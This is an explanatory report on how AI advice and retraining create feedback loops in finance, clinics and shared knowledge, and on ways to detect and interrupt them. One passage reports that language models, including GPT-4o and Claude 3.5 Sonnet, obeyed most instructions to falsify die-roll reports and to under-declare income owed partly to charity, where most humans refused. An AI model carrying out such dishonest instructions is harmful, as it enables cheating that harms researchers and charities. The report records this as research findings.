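Large groups usually benefit from having many independent opinions. Suppose each of 100 funds misjudges the value of a share by about $10. If their errors are independent, the average of their estimates is off by about $1. If half of the variance in each fund's error comes from a model they all share, the average is off by about $7. With 10,000 funds it would still be off by about $7, because the shared part of the error does not average out.

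*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) applies this idea to AI agents that act for financial firms. In the paper's model, building the agents on the same foundation model, a general-purpose AI system, creates a minimum level of risk that remains however many agents there are. If the agents also defer to one another, that minimum can rise. If they defer more in a crisis, they can even start to move together without a shared fault to trigger it.

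Nagaraj and Lee conclude that watching for problems can't remove this shared risk, and that firms would have to limit their dependence on any one model in advance. This result follows from the structure of their own model, and they call its numbers illustrative. They have not estimated how much real firms' errors overlap.

Lee also worked on the experiment in which language models rarely herded. The two papers are compatible because a model that never copies other traders can still make the same mistake in thousands of accounts.

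Hansen and Lee report that the International Monetary Fund in 2024 listed herding among the most frequently cited risks of generative AI in capital markets. They also report that the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, warned in 2024 about reliance on similar models, and that the Bank of England raised concerns in 2025 about market concentration. Their experiment gives some reason to worry less about herding, at least with models that have no extra guidance, but not about reliance on similar models or market concentration.

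Axios' *How artificial intelligence could upend global financial stability* (2023) quotes a blog post in which Bank of England staff warned that if several firms trade with models they can't interpret, neither the firms nor their supervisors can easily predict the effect on markets. It also quotes researchers who expect AI to speed up the spread of the best methods for measuring risk. Each firm could then use a better method, while the market as a whole uses fewer different methods.

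### Do market studies complete the judgment loop?

Some trading algorithms learn from markets that other algorithms have influenced. In simulations by Dou, Goldstein and Ji, which Hansen and Lee describe, algorithms that learn by trial and error came to coordinate their trades and earned more than they could have in a competitive market. This is collusion rather than herding, because herding traders copy one another without coordinating. The algorithms learned from the effects of one another's decisions, but the simulations included no human judgment that could get worse.

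None of these studies trained a model on trades that people had made with an earlier model's advice. Hansen and Lee prompted language models that were already trained, and did not train new ones on the resulting trades. The experiments with professionals did not involve AI, and the losses of 2007 spread through prices. In June 2026, Hansen and Lee said that generative AI was still too new in finance for its effects on whole markets to have appeared.

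If many of a stockbroker's customers asked a chatbot what to buy, the broker could create such a loop by training an advice model on their orders. Unlike the clinic, the broker would soon have an outside check, because later prices show which trades made money. But that check can fail when many people follow the same advice. Their purchases push the price up, so the advice looks correct for a while, and a model trained on those profits learns to repeat it.

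## Why do costs to other people drop out of decisions and data?

Suppose a patient with a cold asks for an antibiotic, which cannot help him, and his doctor prescribes one to keep him happy. If this helps resistant bacteria spread, most of the harm will fall on strangers, perhaps years later. The clinic's database records the prescription and may record the patient's satisfaction, but it doesn't record harm to strangers. A model trained to imitate these records learns to prescribe antibiotics for colds.

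The cost to other people drops out of the decision because neither the doctor nor the patient bears much of it, and out of the data because nobody records it. A doctor who worries about antibiotic resistance can take that cost into account by refusing to prescribe, and the model will then learn from her refusals. But it learns her concern only as far as it changes what she does. *Culturally-Attuned Moral Machines* (2023) trained an AI system on people playing a cooking game, in which one chef could leave an onion on a bridge for another. Helping took time that the chef could have spent on her own soups, so each onion she left was evidence of concern for the other player. If her partner never needed an onion, a chef who would gladly have helped would leave the same record as one who didn't care.

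### How concern for others could fade

An invented example shows how a small loss of concern could build up. Suppose people often face choices that would benefit them at a neighbor's expense. Their concern is the weight they give to the neighbor's loss, where 1 means that it counts as much as their own. They ask an assistant for advice, which has a weight of 0.8 in their decision, while their own concern has a weight of 0.2. The assistant has learned from earlier decisions, but its advice preserves only 90% of the concern in them. Each round of retraining then gives

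new recorded concern = 0.2 × unaided concern + 0.8 × 0.9 × old recorded concern.

If unaided concern stays at 1, recorded concern falls from 1 to 0.92, then to 0.86, and eventually settles at 0.71. At first, people turn down a gain of $100 if it would cost the neighbor more than $100, but by the end they turn it down only if it would cost him more than $140. Recorded concern stops falling because people keep adding some of their own, which has the same role as the stable signal in Hardt's model.

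Now suppose people also get used to the decisions they make with the assistant's help. After each round, their unaided concern moves a fifth of the way toward the concern in the latest decisions. Concern then keeps falling toward zero. After 20 rounds, recorded concern is down to 0.39 and unaided concern to 0.47, and in the long run both shrink by 4% a round. The participants who judged faces with Glickman and Sharot's network took on its bias in a similar way, although nobody else's interests were at stake.

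Whether recorded concern rises or falls depends entirely on the 90%, the share of the concern in earlier decisions that the advice preserves. If the advice preserved all of it, recorded concern would not change. If the advice added 10% instead of removing 10%, and unaided concern stayed at 1, recorded concern would rise to 1.67.

When a user asks an assistant about a decision that affects a neighbor, some of the neighbor's costs may be left out because he isn't there to give his side. If the developer trains on ratings, only the user rates the advice. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (2026) points out that developers usually build assistants around a single user, even though the consequences can reach people who never use them. Cheng and colleagues found that flattery makes people less willing to repair a conflict, which is another reason to expect users to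 neglect costs to others. But an assistant can also remind a user of a neighbor he had forgotten, so only experiments can show which effect is stronger.

### Experiments on AI and concern for others

The clearest evidence of harm comes from experiments in which people hand over a task completely. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, showed participants ten die rolls and paid them one cent for every point they reported. Of those who reported the rolls themselves, 95% were honest. Others had to leave the reporting to a simple computer program, and their honesty depended on how they instructed it:

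| How people gave instructions | Share who asked for honest reports |
|---|---|
| Stated what to report for each roll | About 75% |
| Chose example data for the program to learn from | About 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

Köbis and colleagues think vague instructions make cheating easier because people can profit from cheating without explicitly asking for it. The second row is especially relevant to the judgment loop because choosing training data is one way to get a dishonest result without explicitly requesting one.

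Four language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, also obeyed 79% to 98% of written instructions to report a six every time. Most human helpers refused such instructions, even though they would have earned more by obeying. Newer models may refuse more often.

Only the researchers lost money from false reports of die rolls, so Köbis and colleagues ran another study in which cheating left less money for a charity. Participants earned some income and then declared it, and 35% of the declared amount went to the Red Cross. They aimed to declare 82.9% of their income when they instructed a machine and 85.0% when they instructed a person, a small but statistically significant difference. The difference in compliance was again larger, with models following about 60% of instructions to declare nothing and people following at most about 40%.

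Some of this harm may come from delegation in general. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* describes an experiment by Hamman and colleagues in which people chose other people to make donations for them. They tended to pick whoever would give least, so donations fell even though no AI was involved. The paper itself reports that delegating to artificial agents made people more cooperative in a game about a shared risk. Delegation can therefore help or harm other people, depending on the task.

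Advice leaves the decision with the person, and its effects are less consistent. *Corrupted by Algorithms?* (Leib, Köbis and colleagues, 2023) found that advice encouraging dishonesty made people less honest, but advice encouraging honesty did not make them more honest, whether the advice came from an AI or a human. If the same asymmetry held for concern about others, good advice in one round could not make up for bad advice in another. By contrast, *Chatbot or Humanaut?* (Babin and Chauhan, 2026) found that both AI and human advice made people treat others better in three games that measure generosity and cooperation, and that human advice had the larger effect.

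Other experiments have found little or no effect. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants decided how to divide a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Participants gave an average of £25.80 if they had discussed the choice with ChatGPT, £28.30 if they had talked to another participant, and £30.40 if they had no advice. None of these differences was statistically significant, but the figures are compatible with anything from ChatGPT lowering donations by about £10 to raising them by about £1. The experiment was too small to detect an 8% fall, like the first step in the invented example, which would be only £2.40.

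The same study shows that an assistant can express more concern for others in one setting than in another. When the researchers asked the model how it would divide the money, it gave the full £97 to charity all 20 times. When it suggested an amount in conversation, the average was £37, close to the £36 that human advisers suggested. Maier and colleagues think the model adapted to each user's point of view. A developer who tested only the model's stated preferences would greatly overestimate how much generosity its advice encourages.

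Working with AI might also affect how people treat others afterward. Pisch, Undorf and colleagues (2025), in *Collaborating with LLM-based Chatbots Can Reduce Prosociality*, had 158 people solve a language task with either a person or an AI assistant, then measured their generosity and attitudes toward others. Among women only, those who had worked with AI were less prosocial. Because the effect appeared in only one subgroup of a small sample, it needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it much.

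Other people's disapproval normally discourages selfishness, but advice can weaken this effect. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?*, Leib, Köbis and Soraperra (2025) let evaluators spend their own money to punish selfish decisions. Evaluators punished selfishness less if the person had received advice to be selfish than if she had received none, and more if she had ignored advice to be generous. The punishment did not depend on whether the advice came from AI or a person.

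Advice may also spare people the effort of thinking about a moral problem. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2025) found that people followed a chatbot's moral advice just as readily when it gave no reasons. The same was true when the researchers attributed the advice to a moral adviser, so people seem to follow advice because it is convenient, and chatbots make it available at any time.

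None of these experiments on delegation or advice trained a new model on the participants' decisions, so they can't show whether a small change would build up over several rounds, fade away or provoke a reaction. They also measured different behaviors, and someone who lies to a researcher for a few cents may still treat her neighbor well.

### Cai's skill trap

Cai's model of the economy combines the data-quality externality, the damage that copied answers do to shared data, with a loss of skill.

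In the model, each worker tries to make a decision that matches current conditions, which she can't observe directly. Conditions drift over time, so old data gradually lose their value. Her precision is 1 divided by her expected squared error, and it depends on the share of the work, a, that she leaves to AI:

precision = skill + (1 − a) × her own new evidence + a × (data quality + the AI's own new evidence).

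Before AI arrives, a beginner has a skill of 13.5 and gathers new evidence that adds 1, for a total precision of 14.5. Data quality is 34.5, and the AI's own new evidence adds only 0.08. If she leaves everything to the AI, her precision rises to about 48 and her expected squared error falls by 70%. Using the AI costs little, so she has a strong incentive to do this.

A worker learns only a quarter as much from work she leaves to the AI as from work she does herself. If she relies on it for long, her skill levels off at about 16, while people who work unaided eventually reach almost 30. She is caught in a skill trap because, below a certain level of skill, the AI is so much better than she is that she stops practicing, and without practice she never gets above that level.

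The data also get worse, because the database records what workers decide but not the evidence behind it. New evidence determines about 7% of a beginner's decision (1 out of 14.5) when she decides for herself, but less than 0.2% (0.08 out of 48) when she leaves the decision to the AI. The information a decision adds depends on the square of this share, so by this formula a decision she makes herself adds about 1,700 times as much as one she leaves to the AI. An expert's own decision adds about four times as much as a beginner's, so the loss of skill also makes future data worse.

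Each worker is one of many, so her choice has almost no effect on the AI she will use next year, and she ignores that effect. Cai compares the resulting choices with those of an imaginary planner who sets every worker's AI use and takes the effect on data into account. He considers two economies, one in which new workers arrive with different levels of skill and one in which they are all beginners.

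| New workers | Who decides | Share of work left to AI | Average skill | Data quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed | No AI yet | 0% | 25.5 | 34.5 |
| Mixed | Workers | 73% | 20.3 | 22.6 |
| Mixed | Planner | 40% | 23.8 | 28.8 |
| Beginners | No AI yet | 0% | 25.4 | 34.5 |
| Beginners | Workers | 88% | 16.8 | 18.1 |
| Beginners | Planner | 39% | 21.7 | 27.4 |

The planner raises data quality by 27% in the mixed economy and by 51% in the economy of beginners. Some workers still remain in the trap because they couldn't rebuild their skill within a normal career. When workers make their own choices, the loss of skill and data eventually cancels almost all the benefit of AI. Average welfare at any moment ends up only 0.3% higher than without AI in the mixed economy and 1.1% higher in the economy of beginners.

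Once the economy has fully adjusted, the planner's choices raise welfare by a further 5.9% or 12.3%. These figures leave out the losses during the transition. Workers who cut back on AI make worse decisions immediately, while skill and data take decades to recover. When Cai's planner counts the transition and gives less weight to later benefits, the gain shrinks to about 1.5% in the mixed economy and 0.3% in the economy of beginners. So even if the model is right, large long-run damage does not make a strong case for drastic restrictions now.

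The size of the trap also depends on how much people learn while using AI, which Cai infers from short experiments. He estimates that the Turkish students who practiced with a plain chatbot learned 83% as much over a month as the textbook group. He then assumes, though the experiment did not test this, that the shortfall compounds every month, so that over a year they would learn only 11% as much. If work with AI taught people three-quarters as much as unaided work, the division into trapped workers and experts would disappear, although the planner could still improve long-run welfare by several percent.

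### When new data don't depend on people's choices

AI systems can generate some of their own training data. Cai accepts that this works where a system can check its attempts quickly and precisely, as in games, formal mathematics and the prediction of protein structures. In those fields, his assumption that AI adds almost no new evidence is wrong. The assumption is more plausible for legal strategy or a patient's vague fatigue, where results come late and people may disagree about whether they were good.

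Cai bases the assumption on research into model collapse. Much of that research left out the safeguards described earlier, such as keeping the original data, so his figure may be too low even outside mathematics. He also tried a value ten times as high, which made the trap worse because workers relied on the AI even more, but that value was still lower than the new evidence a beginner gathers.

The externality is much weaker where laboratory results or other outcomes enter the data regardless of who made the decision. It may also be weaker for a hospital that trains a model only on its own doctors' decisions, because the hospital bears more of the damage. In Cai's model, all workers share one database, and the AI improves only through that data. Real developers also improve their AI systems through better design and more computing power.

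When a model gets worse, users may react in ways that make the next one worse too. *Human-AI Interactions and Societal Pitfalls* (Castro, Gao and Martin, 2023) analyzes people who want AI to produce work that suits their taste but need time to explain what they want. People with common tastes accept the AI's first answer, those with less common tastes explain themselves, and those with the most unusual tastes do the work without AI. When the next model trains on the results, its output becomes more uniform. Some people may then decide that explaining their taste is no longer worth the trouble, which makes the following model's output more uniform still.

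As the model moves further from what people want, however, some of them explain their wishes more fully or stop using it, which restores variety. Castro and colleagues show that output can then cycle instead of becoming ever more uniform. This correction works because the user dislikes the result. The neighbor in the invented example suffers from the advice but never sees it, and he can't improve it by writing a better request.

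### How good advice could erode shared knowledge

*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models two benefits of effort. When a doctor works on a case, she helps her own patient and adds a little to the community's general knowledge, but she is rewarded only for helping the patient.

Good decisions in the model require both general knowledge and knowledge of the particular case. X is the precision of general knowledge, and Y is the precision of what a person knows about her own case. G(X) and G(Y) are her chances of getting each part right. In the simplest version, her expected payoff is

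G(X) × G(Y) − cost of effort.

AI advice about the case increases Y directly, so the better the advice, the less she gains from her own effort. General knowledge has the opposite effect, because a doctor who understands diseases gains more from examining a patient closely. The community's general knowledge then changes as follows:

new X = 1 / (1 / (X + additions from everyone's effort) + drift).

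The drift represents knowledge going out of date, for example when new diseases appear. When advice is accurate, people make less effort, so they produce less new knowledge to replace what goes out of date. Effort is less rewarding when there is less general knowledge, so people reduce it again.

Whether knowledge recovers depends on how strongly people's effort responds to its reward. The threshold is an elasticity of 4, at which a 1% fall in the reward reduces effort by about 4%. When general knowledge is scarce, halving it reduces the effort needed to maintain it to a quarter. If the elasticity is 2, people's effort falls only to half, so knowledge grows back. If it is 6, their effort falls to an eighth, and knowledge keeps shrinking.

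Below an elasticity of 4, better advice lowers the long-run level of general knowledge, but a community that starts with any knowledge still reaches that level. Above 4, as long as the advice isn't too accurate, a community that starts with plenty of knowledge keeps most of it, while one that starts with too little loses it all. More accurate advice raises the amount a community needs to avoid that loss. Past a certain accuracy, general knowledge disappears however much the community started with, and a slight improvement in the advice can be enough to cause the collapse. The advice is still accurate, but nobody in this model can use it, just as someone who knows nothing about disease would find a precise description of a patient's symptoms useless.

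Moderately accurate advice can make people better off in the long run, but very accurate advice makes them worse off. Under the paper's assumptions, in very large communities where collapse is possible, the best accuracy is more than four-fifths of the level that makes collapse certain, so a small misjudgment could do great harm.

Tools that help people pool what they have learned increase general knowledge and make effort more worthwhile, the opposite of what personal advice does. The same AI system may both pool knowledge and give advice. Acemoglu and colleagues show that very accurate advice still destroys general knowledge in that case, provided pooling does not improve too quickly as the advice gets better.

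### How likely is a collapse?

The paper is theoretical and does not estimate whether effort responds strongly enough to rewards for a collapse. At an elasticity above 4, a 10% cut in the reward would reduce effort by more than a third. In the knapsack experiment described earlier, a tenfold increase in the bonus barely changed people's scores, which suggests a much weaker response. But a short puzzle is a poor guide to how hard people will study for a career. Acemoglu and colleagues add that institutions can keep effort steady, for example by requiring doctors to complete years of training.

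If synthetic data from AI adds a fixed amount of general knowledge in each period, the community's knowledge settles at a level above zero instead of disappearing completely. More accurate personal advice still lowers that level, because people contribute less themselves.

*Your LLM needs a grandmother*, an essay on the paper, criticizes the paper's model for assuming that everyone is identical and lives for only one period. It draws on anthropological research into grandmothers, who use their long experience to help younger relatives survive. Many professions have people whose main work is similarly to preserve and pass on what they know. AI advice wouldn't discourage them, because they aren't working for the private reward that the advice replaces. The same would be true of people who value learning for its own sake.

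In a made-up example, drift keeps general knowledge from ever exceeding 100, and a few devoted people add 1 unit in each period. If nobody else makes any effort, the formula gives a long-run level of 9.5. With four times as many devoted people, the level is still only about 18. They can prevent a total collapse, but they can't replace the effort of everyone else.

Having several generations at work is not enough to solve the problem. In Cai's model, careers last 30 years on average, and new workers join as others leave. Data quality still falls as the experts from before AI retire, because their replacements have relied on AI from the start. Experienced people can protect knowledge permanently only if enough beginners become experts.

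*Discussion of "AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse" and the geopolitical backdrop* argues that the original paper's model understates the danger. It says financial markets pay well for private predictions but poorly for checking and sharing knowledge, which pushes people further toward what AI already encourages. The piece offers no data to support this.

The best-known evidence that AI reduces shared knowledge comes from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions. Cai cites a study by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, who found that weekly contributions fell by 25% after ChatGPT's release. Acemoglu and colleagues cite a study by Lyu and colleagues, who found that people read and wrote less on Wikipedia about subjects that ChatGPT covers well.

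These declines fit the model, in which people who get a personal answer no longer help to produce a public one. But the number of posts doesn't measure knowledge. If most of the missing questions already had answers elsewhere on the site, the public lost little. Programmers may also be solving as many new problems as before but discussing them with a chatbot. Other programmers would then lose access to the solutions, though the company that runs the chatbot may be able to train its next AI on them. In the model, general knowledge collapses because people stop working things out, and a fall in public posts can't show whether that has happened.

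## How can the feedback loop be detected?

Organizations usually check a model by comparing its answers with the ones people recorded. If those people saw the model's answers first, the check overstates the model's accuracy. Suppose a model is wrong in 10% of cases, and the radiologists who use it adopt 60% of its errors, correct the rest, and never overrule a correct answer. Their labels then repeat the model's error in 6% of cases, so the model agrees with their labels 96% of the time, although it is right only 90% of the time. If the radiologists become less careful and adopt 90% of its errors, its measured accuracy rises to 99%.

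*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) measured how much a language model's score rises when it is graded against labels from people who saw its suggestions. In an experiment with 410 annotators, only some of whom saw suggestions, the researchers scored the model against each group's labels separately. They used the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalizes both false alarms and missed cases. For some labels, the score was as much as 0.56 higher against the assisted annotators. The tasks were subjective, so the unassisted labels were not necessarily right, but the gap still shows that seeing the suggestions can greatly affect the score.

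Many organizations also use software that warns them when their data change. Such changes can have an outside cause, such as an aging population, or come from the model itself. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) cites research showing that the effects of a feedback loop may appear only after a model has been in use for some time. Even then, an alarm for falling accuracy won't go off if people increasingly agree with the model.

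### Simulated and deployed hospital models

Early evidence on retraining clinical models came from simulations. In *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020) trained models to predict death from records of about 31,000 intensive care stays. In the simulation, a false prediction of death could lead a doctor to give only palliative care, so the patient died and the next model learned from that death. The researchers varied the type of model, the retraining method and how often doctors trusted the model.

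When doctors always trusted the model, its false positive rate (among patients who would have survived, the share it predicted would die) kept rising. In one of these tests, the AUC, a common measure of accuracy, hardly changed. The AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher risk score to a random patient who dies than to a random patient who survives. It depends only on the order of the scores, so an error that raises all of them without changing their order does not affect it.

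Retraining on only the latest year of data was among the worst methods, and the damage grew more slowly when doctors trusted the models less. Adam and colleagues detected the damage by testing the models on patients whose records no model had influenced. A hospital without such patients would count many of the false alarms as correct predictions.

In *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022) simulated the opposite effect with data from 130,000 patients. A correct warning could lead to treatment that saved the patient, which then taught the next model that dangerous symptoms were harmless. They varied the share of correct warnings that prevented the outcome from 5% to 75%, and set each model to catch 90% of deaths. Even at 5%, a single retraining cut one model's specificity, the share of survivors it correctly classified as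 safe, from 44% to 27%.

In the version of the study published in 2023, models lost 9% to 39% of their specificity after one retraining, according to HealthDay's *No Universally Effective Model Updating Approach Available in ICU Setting*. A new model for predicting death lost 8% to 15% if the hospital was already using a model for kidney injury, because preventing kidney injury also prevents some deaths.

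Accuracy checks make a model look worse than it is when its warnings save patients, and better than it is when doctors adopt its mistakes. A hospital can't separate these effects using the accuracy score alone.

*Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment* (Colacci, Adam and colleagues, 2025) measured how clinicians respond to CHARTwatch, a model that has warned staff at a Toronto hospital about deteriorating patients since 2020. The researchers surveyed clinicians and reviewed patient charts for 100 consecutive alerts. Clinicians disagreed with 34 of the alerts, and the closest simulated setting was one in which 10% of correct alerts prevented the outcome. In simulations based on these findings, each retraining lowered the AUC by less than 2%, but the losses accumulated. Vaid and colleagues had earlier found a fall of 9.5% after one retraining, with only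 half as many prevented outcomes, so the damage can vary greatly between models.

Retraining can also help. In *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, retraining every six months raised the average AUC from 0.875 to 0.893 over six years. But the simulation used past emergency visits, with no feedback from the model to the doctors. In practice, developers often can't avoid that feedback. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* explains that when developers in Scotland built the fourth version of a score that predicts emergency admissions, family doctors could already see the third version and act on it.

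### Checking a random sample

A clinic can measure accuracy directly by finding the right answer for a random sample of cases. Sühr and colleagues recommend asking outside experts to confirm diagnoses or following up with patients later. The sample has to include patients the model classified as healthy, or it will miss undetected infections.

A modest sample is enough to reveal a large error. If a model is right 90% of the time, its score on 400 random cases will usually fall between 87% and 93%, well below the misleading 96%. Small declines require much larger samples. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 90% to 89%, the clinic would need to check almost 15,000 cases before the fall and as many after it.

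Rare illnesses cause a similar problem. If 50 of the clinic's 5,000 patients have an infection, a random sample of 400 will contain only about four of them. The clinic could check a larger share of the patients with suspicious symptoms and give each of them less weight in the average, but this works only if someone knows which symptoms are suspicious.

Experts should not see the model's answer or the recorded diagnosis, since either could influence them. Even then, they may share the model's mistakes if they use similar software in their own work. They may also not reach a clear answer, as with almost half of the knee X-rays described earlier. Later outcomes don't depend on expert opinion, but they can take years to appear, and treatment can change them.

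### Finding out what people would decide without AI

The clinic can also hide the model's advice for a random selection of patients. Because the selection is random, any systematic difference between the two groups' diagnoses comes from the advice. Checking both groups' diagnoses against laboratory results then shows whether the advice helps or harms.

Detecting a feedback loop can take decades. In the invented clinic, doctors caught 80% of infections on their own and 74% with the first model. Detecting that difference reliably would take about 770 infections in each group. The clinic sees 50 infections a year, so it would need about 30 years or the cooperation of many other clinics.

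Withholding advice also deprives some patients of its benefits. Adam and colleagues argue that clinics would not accept random changes to a model's decisions, because doctors would lose trust in a model that treated similar patients differently. Doctors may object less, however, to seeing no suggestion than to seeing an inconsistent one.

The comparison also misses lasting effects on the doctors. If they have lost skill or absorbed the model's habits, they will do worse in both groups. To measure these effects, researchers would have to withhold the model from some doctors or clinics for months or years.

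Developers can avoid some of these problems before launch by running a model silently, so that nobody sees its predictions. *DEPLOYR* (2023) describes software that Stanford researchers used to test twelve models this way on live patient records. The doctors' decisions then can't depend on the new model. But if they are still using an older model, the new one is tested on records that the older one has influenced.

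Another method is to have doctors record a diagnosis before they see the model's advice and a final one afterward. This takes extra time with every patient, but it shows when the advice changes a doctor's mind. If the first diagnosis becomes a formality, doctors may enter anything to reach the next screen.

Doctors' first diagnoses can also drift toward the model's, as people's judgments of faces drifted toward those of Glickman and Sharot's network. Suppose doctors' first diagnoses match an unchanged model 80% of the time in January and 88% in December. The doctors may have learned from the model or picked up its mistakes, or the patients may have become easier to diagnose. To find out, the clinic needs cases with known answers, so it can count how often doctors share the model's right answers and how often they share its wrong ones.

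Periodic tests without AI measure unaided skill more directly. They take working time and require unfamiliar cases with reliable answers. They are also hard to interpret without results from before the doctors started using the model or from similar doctors who never used it. Doctors may concentrate harder during a test than on a busy afternoon, which would hide a loss of attention. A test of only common illnesses would miss a loss of skill with rare ones. The clinic could also show doctors deliberately wrong suggestions on past cases, where no patient is at risk, to test whether they still notice the errors.

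### Looking for signs in the record

Some signs of feedback are visible without new ground truth. Adam and colleagues propose comparing the share of recorded positive cases that the model flags before and after it is deployed. In the invented clinic, this share rose from 36 of 40 infections to 36 of 37. A difference that large would occur by chance about one time in five, so the clinic would need more than twice as many cases to be reasonably confident that it was not due to chance.

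In their simulations, Adam and colleagues detected feedback after 20 to 440 new patients. When they trained the first model on only 100 patients, its false positive rate had more than doubled by the time they detected feedback. The test also doesn't show whether the model's influence is good or bad, because the share rises whether doctors accept correct or wrong suggestions.

The clinic could also ask two doctors to diagnose the same patients separately and track whether they agree more often over time. This doubles the diagnostic work for those patients, and a rise in agreement is ambiguous. Suppose the doctors answer a yes-or-no question, each is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. They agree in 68% of cases. If agreement rises to 82%, each may now be right 90% of the time, with errors still independent. But they may also be no more accurate than before and both be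 wrong in 11% of cases instead of 4%. Shared training or new medical guidelines can also increase agreement, even if the doctors never use AI.

The model's influence is easier to study if the record shows what each doctor saw. Vaid and colleagues recommend tracking how and when doctors act on predictions, and warn that hospitals may have to stop using a model until their software can do this. A useful log would include the model's version, its suggestion and the time the doctor saw it. The log would still miss advice from a chatbot on the doctor's phone and the lasting influence of earlier suggestions.

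Software that detects machine-written text can find some of the missing cases, but a one-word diagnosis gives it almost nothing to analyze. False alarms are also a problem when AI use is rare. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 longer notes are machine-written, and that a detector finds 90 of them but also flags 2% of the human-written ones. More than two-thirds of the 288 flagged notes would then be human-written.

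### Estimating feedback from three models

Hardt shows how to estimate the strength of feedback by comparing the predictions of three successive models, without any record of what people saw. In his theory of retraining, each new prediction equals a stable signal plus the feedback strength times the previous prediction. The stable signal cancels out when the developer subtracts one prediction from the next, so each change in the prediction is the previous change multiplied by the feedback strength. Three models give two changes, and dividing the second by the first gives an estimate of the feedback strength.

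Suppose three successive models give the same patient scores of 0, 0.2 and 0.36. The changes are 0.2 and 0.16, so

feedback strength = 0.16 / 0.2 = 0.8

stable signal = 0.2 − 0.8 × 0 = 0.2.

The developer can then predict that retraining will end at 0.2 / (1 − 0.8) = 1. If training penalizes large predictions, the same calculation still gives the correct endpoint, but it understates both the feedback strength and the signal. The developer can correct both by multiplying each by 1 plus the penalty.

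The method takes almost no extra work if the developer has kept the old models, but it works only if the predictions have changed. Near a stable point, the changes are so small that random errors in training can hide them. The simple calculation also assumes that each model trains only on data from the period when the previous one was in use.

This estimate of feedback strength fails if people's reliance on the model changes. Suppose doctors who would score the patient at 1 on their own give the model a weight of 0.8 in the first round and 0.9 in the second. The models' scores are then 0, 0.2 and 0.28, and the estimated feedback strength is 0.08 / 0.2 = 0.4. This is half the original strength of 0.8, even though the doctors now rely on the model more. The estimate is wrong because the calculation treats the entire second change in score as an effect of the model's previous score, when part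 of it came from the doctors' new behavior.

A fourth model can make this mistake visible. If the doctors' reliance stays at 0.9, the next score is 0.352, and the ratio of the last two changes gives an estimate of 0.072 / 0.08 = 0.9. Two estimates as different as 0.4 and 0.9 show that something has changed. But if reliance, skill or the mix of patients keeps changing, no pair of changes reliably gives the right answer.

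Even a perfect estimate doesn't reveal the ground truth, because the method recovers what the doctors believe, including their mistakes. In the earlier example, where the doctors would all choose 0.6 although the right score is 1, the method correctly predicts that retraining will end at 0.6.

### The trade-off between influence and learning

Rodemann and colleagues prove their trade-off between changing people and learning about them for models that change the sample they train on. They calculate an upper limit on how much worse such a model can perform in the original population than the best available model. The limit has one part for ordinary sampling error and another that grows with the share of the sample that reacted to the predictions.

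More data reduce the sampling error, but they don't remove the error caused by people reacting to the model if the same share of people keeps reacting. Repeated retraining can also raise the upper limit on the error, exponentially if people and models respond strongly enough to each other. The first model in the sequence therefore has the tightest guarantee. Later data are still useful for estimating how strongly people react.

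Rodemann and colleagues illustrate the theory with records of 60,147 people in Germany who lost their jobs in 2012. An employment agency might predict who will stay unemployed and offer those people training, which changes the outcome it predicted. Within 14 days, 1,816 people (3%) had at least one change in their records, which the researchers treat as a reaction to predictions. With 95% confidence, the model's average error in the population exceeds its average error in the training data by at most 0.30. Sampling accounts for 0.01 of that limit and the assumed reactions for 0.29. The possible gap is large, since always predicting a 50% chance gives an error of 0.69 on the same scale.

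These are worst-case limits, and the actual error could be much smaller. The trade-off concerns only what an organization can guarantee, so a model that changes many decisions may still be accurate. To apply the theory, the organization has to know how many people reacted. A clinic can't tell this from final diagnoses alone, but if it also records first diagnoses, it can at least count how often doctors changed their minds.

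## How can the feedback loop be interrupted?

The clinic can interrupt the loop when a doctor makes a decision, when the database records it, or when the next model trains on it. Most remedies have an immediate drawback, such as taking up doctors' time or causing a few extra wrong diagnoses, while the benefit comes later and goes partly to other people. How people are paid and what the law requires may therefore matter as much as design.

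### Making people think before they accept advice

Cognitive forcing means designing software so that people have to think for themselves before they can accept its advice. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested it with 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and chose a replacement with a similar flavor. A simulated AI made suggestions but misidentified the ingredient in a quarter of the meals.

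Some participants saw each suggestion immediately, with an explanation. Others saw it only after making their own choice, waiting 30 seconds or clicking a button. The table combines these three forcing designs, which did not differ significantly from one another.

| Help from AI | Right ingredient, all meals | Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | Accepted the AI's wrong ingredient |
|---|---|---|---|
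| None | 42% | 49% | n/a |
| Suggestion with explanation | 56% | 8% | 64% |
| Suggestion with forced thinking | 57% | 27% | 48% |

Forced thinking more than tripled the share of correct choices on meals where the AI was wrong, although people without AI still did much better on those meals. Overall accuracy hardly changed, which implies that participants did about five percentage points worse when the AI was right. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) likewise objects that forced thinking leads people to reject good advice as well as bad.

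Forced thinking can still be worthwhile for collecting training data, because it produced more of the corrections that the next model needs without making the answers less accurate overall.

Users found the forcing designs more complex. Across all the designs with AI, participants who did better when the AI was wrong also tended to like and trust the system less. A company that chooses its design by user satisfaction may therefore choose one that makes people careless. Forcing also helped some people more than others. When the AI was wrong, the share of people who found both the right ingredient and the best replacement rose from 2% to 11% among those who enjoy mental effort. The smaller rise among the rest, from 3% to 6%, could be chance.

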